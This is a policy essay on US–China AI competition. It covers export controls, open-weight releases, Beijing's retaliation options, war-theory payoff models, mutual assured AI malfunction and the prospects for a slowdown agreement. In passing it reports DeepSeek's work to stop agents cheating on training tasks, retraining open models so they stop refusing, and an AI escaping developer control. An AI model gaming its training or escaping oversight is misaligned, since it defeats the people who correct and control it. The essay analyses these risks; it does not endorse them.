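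In February 2025 a group of prominent Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the launch a pivotal moment but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. A few months later the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with results from its own evaluations. Concordia AI helped write the framework, so it takes part in Chinese safety work as well as being the main source on it. Its reports include plenty of unflattering findings, which makes them more credible.

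Changes inside the companies are more telling than academic papers, which make a commercial model safer only if its developer uses them. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from cheating on their training tasks, and that Moonshot had moved to curb the use of Kimi for hacking.

### How open weights change the argument

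When a company keeps its weights private, it can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards and withdraw a model. It permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights, as UK AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone with the weights can also often train the model not to refuse. So even a careful developer, Chinese or American, would have trouble preventing misuse of an open model.

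For this kind of danger, a lead only delays the public spread of an ability. UK AISI calls this delay "preparation time", in which defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Cost will not hold attackers back for long either. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

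Delaying training to work on safety can leave defenders less time to prepare. Suppose a Chinese company will publish an equivalent of the next American model six months after the American model is due. If the American company delays training by four months, defenders get only two months with its model before everyone has an equivalent. If it trains the model on time and gives it only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they get all six months, and the company can work on safety in the meantime. But a dangerous model then exists sooner, and its developers might lose control of it or let spies steal it.

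The value of preparation time also depends on the threat. Programmers can repair a lot of software in six months, but nobody could prepare a whole population for an engineered disease that quickly.

Holding China back would not close this route, because American companies publish weights too. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is only about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies had published nothing, similar abilities would probably still have become public about three months later, at least in general-purpose models. The delay might have been longer if American companies had felt less pressure to compete with free Chinese models.

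Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right points in the process, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are released (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Keeping models closed does not remove the problem. Chan warns that attackers could divide their work among American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Chan therefore thinks the United States has its own reasons to urge Chinese developers to improve their safety practices.

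### Are Chinese companies closing their best models?

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be moving from open release to keeping their best models private. Releases in the following months only partly fit that pattern. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reported that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 soon after the American and British test. K3.1 Pro is also open.

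But Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some speed for safety, though Z.ai had also worked to make the model good at finding security flaws and advertised that its models had found more than 2,400. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) took GLM-5.3 as a sign that Chinese companies were pushing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases.

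Beijing has begun to take more control over which AI technology leaves the country. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. One aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt both technology that is already public and foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

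Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not stopping open models but was making clear that it could. If Beijing did stop them, fewer dangerous models would reach the public, but outsiders would also find it harder to test Chinese models.

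### Whether the chip shortage makes them less careful

Restrictions could plausibly weaken safety work. A company short of chips has to choose between testing its current model, training the next one and serving its customers. Its engineers also spend time making scarce or unfamiliar hardware work, as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes. Such a company has more reason to skip safety measures that need extra compute, such as monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own models adds about 20 per cent to the compute an activity needs.

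The shortage also encourages open release. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, but still planned to publish the weights so that others could run the model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says Chinese start-ups publish their models partly because they have limited access to chips and partly because the attention helps them attract investors and staff. If so, the controls delay dangerous abilities in China but make Chinese companies more likely to openly release models that have them.

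A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for much of the safety gap, though. Publishing test results takes almost no compute, and basic tests are cheap. The whole annual budget of METR, which tests AI models, is about 0.25 per cent of what Z.ai has raised. Chinese developers also work hard to meet China's content rules, which shows that they can change how their models behave when the law requires it.

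European developers provide a useful comparison because the United States does not restrict their chips in the same way. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and Baswa, 2025) tested whether 10 commercial models could be made to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI security, succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts with Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4, and 96 per cent with a small model from Mistral, a French company. Export controls on China cannot explain Mistral's result. A general shortage of money and computing power still could, because the comparison is between a flagship and a small model.

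Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be more informative. ByteDance and Alibaba have had far more compute than Moonshot or Z.ai, partly by renting chips abroad. If the compute shortage is the main cause, the two larger companies should have stronger safeguards and do more testing for each model they release. After February 2027, when existing data centres need licences under the American rule on rented chips, researchers could also see whether companies that lose rented chips cut back on safety more than companies that never relied on them. If incentives are the main cause, adding tests for hacking and biological weapons to Beijing's registration process should improve safeguards quickly, even without more chips.

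On current evidence, weak incentives probably explain more of the safety gap than the chip shortage does, although the shortage seems to push companies towards open release.

Some Chinese companies have taken precautions while behind. ByteDance's safety department, Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's limits on hacking all date from the second half of 2026, when Chinese models were close to the frontier and had become more dangerous. That timing fits Singer's view in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Beijing has rejected calls to slow down, but Singer thinks its position may change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Holding China further back would postpone those dangers, but it might also postpone the experience that makes its developers careful. They can learn from American models in the meantime, but what they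 learn does not always make them more cautious. According to the Reuters report, Mythos alarmed Beijing about cyberattacks and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

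## How Beijing could respond to being shut out

Chinese companies have mostly responded to American controls by finding ways around them. Their government has so far retaliated through trade, by restricting mineral exports, investigating American chip companies and turning away some of Nvidia's chips. Critics of containment fear that it will eventually steal AI models, sabotage data centres or attack Taiwan.

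### Minerals in return for chips

China dominates the supply of several minerals that chip, car and weapons makers need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also refines most of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. Beijing has used this position repeatedly:

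| Date | American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
| April 2025 | Steep new tariffs | Licences for exports of seven rare earths |
| September to October 2025 | Rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods made with Chinese ones |
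| November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power | Protest and a threat of countermeasures |

China imposed its April 2025 export controls in response to tariffs, so containment does not explain all of its controls. Those it announced on 9 October are more closely linked to containment. Cui points out in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that they came ten days after the American affiliates rule.

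The October controls also copied American methods. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get the ministry's permission before exporting certain magnets and chipmaking materials, even ones made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on items for advanced logic and memory chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Washington has power over factories in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rule, and the notice could have given Beijing some power over them too.

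The part covering foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump and Xi struck a deal in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the new controls and end its investigations of American chip companies. In return, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China kept some leverage. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* reported that the April controls remained in place and that Beijing had not confirmed a White House claim that China would issue general licences.

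Within weeks, Beijing had got Washington to postpone an export control. Supporters of containment have to allow for this, because until the United States finds other mineral suppliers, it can tighten its controls only as far as it can tolerate losing Chinese minerals. The truce did not stop smaller acts of retaliation. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China put 10 American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement.

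### Turning away Nvidia's chips

Beijing has itself sometimes kept American chips out of China. In the summer of 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. When Washington allowed sales of the much better H200 in January 2026, Beijing delayed them for months.

Beijing relented in July and agreed to let AI companies buy Nvidia H200s, but they had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside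 mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that by early November hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in.

The government has meanwhile spent heavily on Chinese chips. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, roughly as much as the first two combined. The first fund dates from 2014, before the controls, but the controls have given Beijing another reason to keep spending.

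Beijing probably does not expect to lose everything if it falls a year behind in AI, since it has left so many chips in Hong Kong. It may be protecting Huawei's market or holding out for a better bargain, but either motive suggests that it expects a long contest. Even the state-run Global Times, in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), quoted a telecoms expert, Xiang Ligang, who said the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time". He thought China could match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available.

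### The response to the November rule

After the rule of 16 November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

A week later, Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports return when the suspension was due to end on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension until 10 January. Its pause on rare earth controls, which Fitzgerald (2026) had reported earlier that month in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, runs until the same date.

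The Straits Times gives several reasons for this restraint. Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, and he was due to meet Trump again in December. Beijing is also waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further.

The timing suits that approach because the pause ends about five weeks before existing data centres need licences to serve large Chinese customers. Beijing can therefore decide, before the rule's full effect is clear, whether to retaliate. The export-control bills in Congress could force Beijing to decide sooner.

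### Stealing a model

If China cannot train a frontier model, it could try to steal one. Trade-secret theft is a familiar problem. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking designs for the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a finished model's weights would be more serious, because China could use the model without training it.

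A wider lead makes theft more rewarding. Stealing a model three months ahead saves about three months, while stealing one 12 months ahead could save a year. Chip controls limit the benefit somewhat, since China would still need a lot of compute to run the model for many users or do research with it. But even a small number of copies could help Chinese developers train their own models or attack computer systems.

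Theft would also undo some of the safety benefit of a lead. If spies copied a dangerous model while an American company paused to study it, China could use it without the company's monitoring or knowledge of the model's faults. The pause would have used up part of the company's lead without keeping the model contained.

### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make nearly all the best AI chips, depend on foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software, so China could not expect to capture a working industry by force. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would also cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of a year's output. As long as China and the United States both rely on these factories, both have a strong reason to avoid a war that would shut the factories down. People in Taiwan call this the "silicon shield".

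Export controls weaken that deterrent for China, which loses less from a war if it cannot buy the best chips anyway, while the United States stands to lose the source of its lead. The Cairo Review essay argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island even if it would not otherwise have considered doing so.

China still has a lot to lose, however, because the controls cover only some chips and Chinese companies buy others from Taiwan. Beijing's claim to the island also long predates the chip industry, so access to chips would be only one consideration in a decision to attack.

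An attack on Taiwan or a blockade might also come too late to stop American AI. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the United States could already have six times as much compute as China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If a war froze the American total and Chinese factories kept adding the 880,000 a year that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, China would need about 16 years to catch up. Chinese output would probably grow, but not enough to close the gap within a year or two. Attacking Taiwan would make more sense as a way to stop American AI if the dangerous systems needed several more generations of chips.

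Moving chip production to the United States would leave China less to gain from attacking Taiwan, but it would also remove one of America's reasons to defend the island.

### Why a declining power might attack first

War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One of his answers concerns shifts in power, and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The argument goes like this:

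1. One country is growing weaker compared with its rival, so it would do better in a war now than in a war later.
2. The rising rival promises not to take advantage of its future strength.
3. Nobody can enforce that promise, and once the rival is stronger, it will gain by breaking it.
4. The declining country therefore expects a worse settlement later than it could get today.
5. It attacks if that expected loss is greater than the cost of fighting and the rival cannot make up the difference with concessions.

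A simplified formula shows the decision. Let *p*₁ be the share of the disputed benefits that the declining country expects to win by fighting now, and *p*₂ the share it expects to have after the shift. Fighting costs *c*, and *k* is the value of concessions that it can keep whatever happens later. Fighting now is worth *p*₁ − *c* and waiting is worth *p*₂ + *k*, so the country attacks if:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c* + *k*

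As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose everything in dispute between China and the United States is worth 100 points, and China could win 40 by fighting today. It expects to end up with 30 if the United States is 12 months ahead when AI becomes decisive, and 10 if it is 24 months ahead. War would cost China 25 points. Sabotage would cost only 4, including the risk of retaliation, but would have just a 50 per cent chance of preventing the shift. If the United States offers no concessions, China's choices are:

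| American lead | Loss from waiting | Net gain from war | Net gain from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | −15 | 1 |
| 24 months | 30 | 5 | 11 |

With these numbers, the longer lead makes war a better option for China than waiting, but sabotage is better than either. War becomes worse than waiting if it has a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear and China counts nuclear war as a loss of 200 points, which raises the expected loss from fighting to 35. It also becomes worse than waiting if Chinese leaders see only an even chance that AI will shift power this much, because the expected loss from a 24-month lead is then 15.

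Concessions worth 10 points would have the same effect, but only if the United States could not take them back, as with chips that China has already received. Renting chips to China is a poor way to reassure Beijing because Washington can cut off access.

The best-known case of an embargo leading to war is Japan in 1941. The United States cut off Japan's oil supply that summer, when Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and Japan attacked in December rather than give up its conquests in China or let the oil run out. China today is in a much less desperate position, because without American chips it falls further behind in AI, but its economy and armed forces still work.

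### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because neither side would survive.

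Under MAIM, a country that made an all-out bid for superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. They might secretly sabotage a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. They would have reason to do this whether or not they expected the project to work, because its owner could dominate them if it succeeded, and the AI would endanger them too if it escaped control.

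Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times as fast, a 12-month lead at that stage would be worth ten years of development at the old rate. Sudden shifts of this kind make preventive attacks more likely.

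Hendrycks and colleagues support some of the same measures as containment. They want governments to track AI chips and keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect China to act against it before it succeeds. A 12- to 24-month lead is not itself a monopoly, but it would look much more like a bid for one if American companies used it to start an intelligence recursion while officials talked of lasting military superiority.

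### Objections to MAIM

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM depends on countries acting before a rival's project succeeds, so they have to know how close it is. Satellites can reveal a data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or designing the next model. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes espionage and more transparency about what happens in data centres. Containment makes this monitoring harder in one respect, because smuggled chips are deliberately hidden, and if the November rule drives Chinese developers away from rented chips, American cloud companies will see less of what they are doing.

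The red line is just as hard to define. Full automation of research is likely to arrive gradually, and by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its own successors. Beijing's known responses have been commercial and diplomatic, which could mean that American companies have not yet reached its red line, or that Beijing has none. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing on clear escalation steps so that neither side is surprised. They also list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among AI's "wicked" problems, which governments have to keep managing because no solution is final.

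The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such a policy could lead to a wider military conflict. If companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and spies, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Better security is otherwise desirable because it protects models from theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But that might also make a strike more tempting.

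They reply more broadly that MAIM already describes the situation countries are in, and that good planning would make it safer. They also think an agreement to halt dangerous projects would be worthless without a threat of force behind it. This fairly answers the charge that they invented the danger, but it does not show that the threats would work. A country may go ahead with its project anyway if it doubts that its rival can detect the project or would dare to attack it.

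### Whether a wide lead is safer than a close race

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, thinks a large American advantage is safer than the alternatives. On Mallaby's 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he called a world in which the two countries managed AI jointly "profoundly more risky". He said the United States was better off the further ahead it was. He thinks China could not make up an 18- to 24-month lead by putting its models to use faster.

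Some theories of war support him. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that great powers are most likely to fight when a challenger is close to overtaking the leader, since both may then expect to win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought wars often begin because governments disagree about who is stronger, which is less likely when one side has a large, obvious advantage. When the United States had the only atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union built its own, partly from stolen designs, rather than attacking to end the monopoly.

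The precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* also concern attacks by the stronger side. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its power, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Israel, which was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A close race in AI might therefore tempt Washington to sabotage Chinese projects before they caught up. A wide lead would reduce that temptation but give Beijing more reason to act.

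The case for a wide lead is strongest when the lead is large, obvious to both sides, and in place before AI can change the balance of power. China would then know that an attack had little chance of working, and it would not face a sudden loss. At three to nine months, the American lead in late 2026 is not large, and China's total compute is too uncertain for the lead to be obvious.

Anthropic wants the lead to grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028, around the time it expects AI to become far more powerful. The resulting balance might be stable, but reaching it would involve the kind of rapid shift in power that Fearon and Powell identified as dangerous. McGuire could fairly reply that the close race is also dangerous and that China has responded to four years of controls without violence. Its decision to leave H200s unused and extend the minerals truce suggests that its leaders do not yet see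 the gap as a threat to their survival. They would have more reason to see it that way if American companies began fully automating AI research while Washington was still tightening the controls.

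## Whether the lead helps or hinders an agreement to slow down

If making AI safe takes longer than the American lead lasts, a slowdown needs China's consent. Some supporters of the controls would keep them and negotiate from strength, while others would trade them for a slowdown. Critics think Beijing will not cooperate on safety with a government that is trying to hold it back. Neither government has offered the other a slowdown, so nobody has tested these views directly. But Trump and Xi's discussions of AI at three meetings in 2026 provide some evidence.

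### Holding the line

Under the third step of Amodei's pacing plan, the United States would coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. In his September essay, he had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He had also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

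In this plan the controls partly replace an agreement, because they slow China down without its consent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, points out that anyone who wants speed limits on American AI therefore has a reason to want the tightest possible controls.

But controls cannot make Chinese developers use their remaining chips carefully, and the plan gives Beijing little reason to ask them to. China would get a slower American programme and a lower risk of catastrophe, but no additional chips. That might be enough to persuade leaders who already feared AI.

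Chinese officials sounded dismissive of the September essay rather than frightened by it. Within two days, the foreign ministry had called it "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer reported, and the commerce ministry had described it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, the telecoms expert, complained in the Global Times that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

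This is weaker evidence about Beijing's terms than it seems. The ministries were rejecting an essay by the head of a company, and Trump did not want a slowdown either. He said it would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Ten days after the ministries' remarks, Xi agreed at the White House to new talks on AI.

### Trading chips for a slowdown

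The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue instead, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Throttling is best understood here as deliberately limiting how fast Chinese AI can advance, most obviously by cutting the compute that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Under the bargain in the article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", the United States would give up throttling and China would accept pacing.

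An agreement would give each side something it cannot easily get alone. American companies could slow down without China overtaking them, and China would avoid both tighter restrictions and being stuck behind the United States. But Beijing has to believe that Washington will tighten the controls if China refuses and relax them if it agrees.

The threat to throttle China is substantial, at least for now, but it may be much weaker in 2030 than in 2027. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would add about six months to the American lead. By 2030 the ratio depends mostly on how well Chinese chip factories do. Under strict enforcement, it could range from 17 if they do badly to 5 if they do well. A ratio of 5 is no higher than Rhodium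 expects under looser controls if the factories do badly.

The promise to relax the controls is harder to make believable than the threat. Congress is considering a ban on Blackwell-class sales, which would make the threat more convincing, but a president could not lift the ban in return for a slowdown.

Washington has also bargained badly with chips before. Trump won a trade truce in October 2025 without offering any chips, then allowed H200 sales six weeks later and apparently got nothing in return, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. He suspended the rule on affiliates in exchange for access to Chinese minerals. A government can relax a given rule only once, and trade negotiators will usually want to exchange it for something other than an agreement to slow down AI.

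Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the original controls, told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation" because no rival should get the military and intelligence advantages of frontier AI. His objection is strongest for equipment, which China could use to make chips for years after a deal collapsed.

China may also not want the chips that the United States is most willing to sell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Blackwell chips or lithography machines would be more tempting, but allowing their sale would reduce the US lead more.

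### Easing the controls first

Some people think such bargaining confirms Beijing's suspicions. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke (2026) takes that fear seriously in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She argues that both governments should keep AI safety separate from their economic disputes and must not use existential risks as leverage.

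That separation is practical for warnings about accidents or advice on testing models. It would be much harder for a slowdown, because compute is one of the main things a slowdown would limit. The two governments would have to discuss how many chips each could have.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, come close to the view that containment undermines cooperation, but they do not ask Washington to drop the controls. They think the controls have slowed China but that it will eventually have very powerful AI anyway. They want the United States to keep competing while reassuring Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened that rule, they might cut corners on safety, move sooner against Taiwan or build a data centre of 5 to 10 gigawatts faster than the United States could.

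The United States could offer this kind of reassurance without giving up any compute, so it is an attractive first step. But it would be hard to reconcile with official talk of lasting military superiority, and Chinese leaders might judge American intentions by the chip rules anyway.

China returned to AI safety talks with the United States in May 2026, while most of the controls were in force. That weakens the case for the stronger demand, that Washington ease the controls before any cooperation can begin.

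### When a country that is behind says yes

A simple example with invented numbers shows what Beijing would have to weigh. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points, which the two countries divide according to who is ahead, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Each country's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | China's share | US payoff | China's payoff |
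|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race under current controls | 40% | 30 | 42 | 18 |
| Both race under much tighter controls | 40% | 15 | 51 | 9 |
| Both slow down, current controls stay | 10% | 15 | 76.5 | 13.5 |
| Both slow down, US eases controls | 10% | 30 | 63 | 27 |
| China secretly races while the US slows down | 35% | 60 | 26 | 39 |
| US secretly races while China slows down | 35% | 10 | 58.5 | 6.5 |

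If both countries race, China's share is 30 because it has some chance of catching up. A slowdown that leaves the controls in place takes away most of that chance and cuts its share to 15. China then gets 13.5 points from slowing down and 18 from racing, so it refuses, even though the slowdown would prevent three-quarters of the risk. If the United States eases the controls as part of the deal, China gets 27 and accepts. The United States gets 63, less than it would like but much more than the 42 it gets from racing.

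Washington would not have to go that far. Let *r* be the risk when both race and *q* the risk when both slow down. China accepts if:

share under the deal > share in a race × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*)

With the risks in the table, China needs a share above 20 per cent. If Beijing thought a race carried only a 10 per cent risk and a slowdown would cut it to 2 per cent, it would need a share of almost 28 per cent. So the less dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is, the more chips they will want in a deal. Evidence of danger from their own models could lead them to accept fewer.

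The word "permanently" in Goldstein and Salib's argument also matters. If Beijing expected its own chip industry to catch up during a slowdown, its share under the deal would be higher and it might agree even while the controls stayed in place, but Washington would then be less keen on the deal.

Threatening tighter controls can also change whether China accepts a deal. If refusing means racing under much tighter controls, China gets only 9 points by refusing and would accept even the deal worth 13.5. This is the best argument for negotiating from strength, but it works only if the extra controls depend on what China does. If Washington imposes them regardless, they reduce what China gets from slowing down as well as from racing. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it would keep controls in place whether or not China slowed down. Threats also make the sabotage and war discussed earlier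 look better by comparison.

Easing the controls before a deal gives China less reason to sign one. With more chips, China might get 24 points from racing, so a deal worth 27 points would gain it only 3 instead of 9. Easing first makes sense if it reduces hostility or builds trust enough to make up for the smaller gain.

An agreement also depends on both governments being realistic about who is winning. Suppose each thinks a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a slowdown 2 per cent, but out of 100 points the United States expects to win 85 in a race and China expects 40. To accept a slowdown, the United States will want at least 78 points and China at least 37. Those add up to 115, so no division satisfies both. If they thought the risk was 40 per cent in a race and 10 per cent in a slowdown, they would want only 57 and 27, and a deal would be possible. Overconfidence is therefore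 most damaging to a deal when neither government is very worried about the risk.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments said they would resume official AI safety talks after a two-year halt, according to Thorbecke. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| Date | Chips and controls | AI talks |
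|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Washington opens sales of H200s | None announced |
| May | H200 sales permitted, renting abroad still legal | Beijing summit discusses guardrails |
| September | No major new chip rule | Washington summit sets up an AI dialogue and agrees on an incident channel |
| 16 to 19 November | New rule on rented compute | Shenzhen meeting discusses human control of AI, including in military decisions |
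| 23 November | Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities join the Entity List | Next Trump–Xi meeting due in mid-December |

At the Beijing summit, the US and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent described it as moving "from opaque to more transparency".

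The White House's short text from that month's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months.

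Bessent later said the dialogue would include exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The November meeting produced a principle on military AI, but the two governments described it differently. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wants the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation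 on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) had predicted that Trump and Xi were unlikely to reach a sweeping deal to slow AI but might cooperate on its most dangerous risks, and that prediction has proved correct.

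### Whether pressure brought Beijing to the table

During the May summit, Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead, and that the American lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails.

The timing does not suggest that new chip restrictions led to these agreements. The governments resumed talks on AI safety in May and agreed on the dialogue and incident channel in September, when Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad and Washington had recently raised the limit on chip sales. The major tightening of restrictions came only in November.

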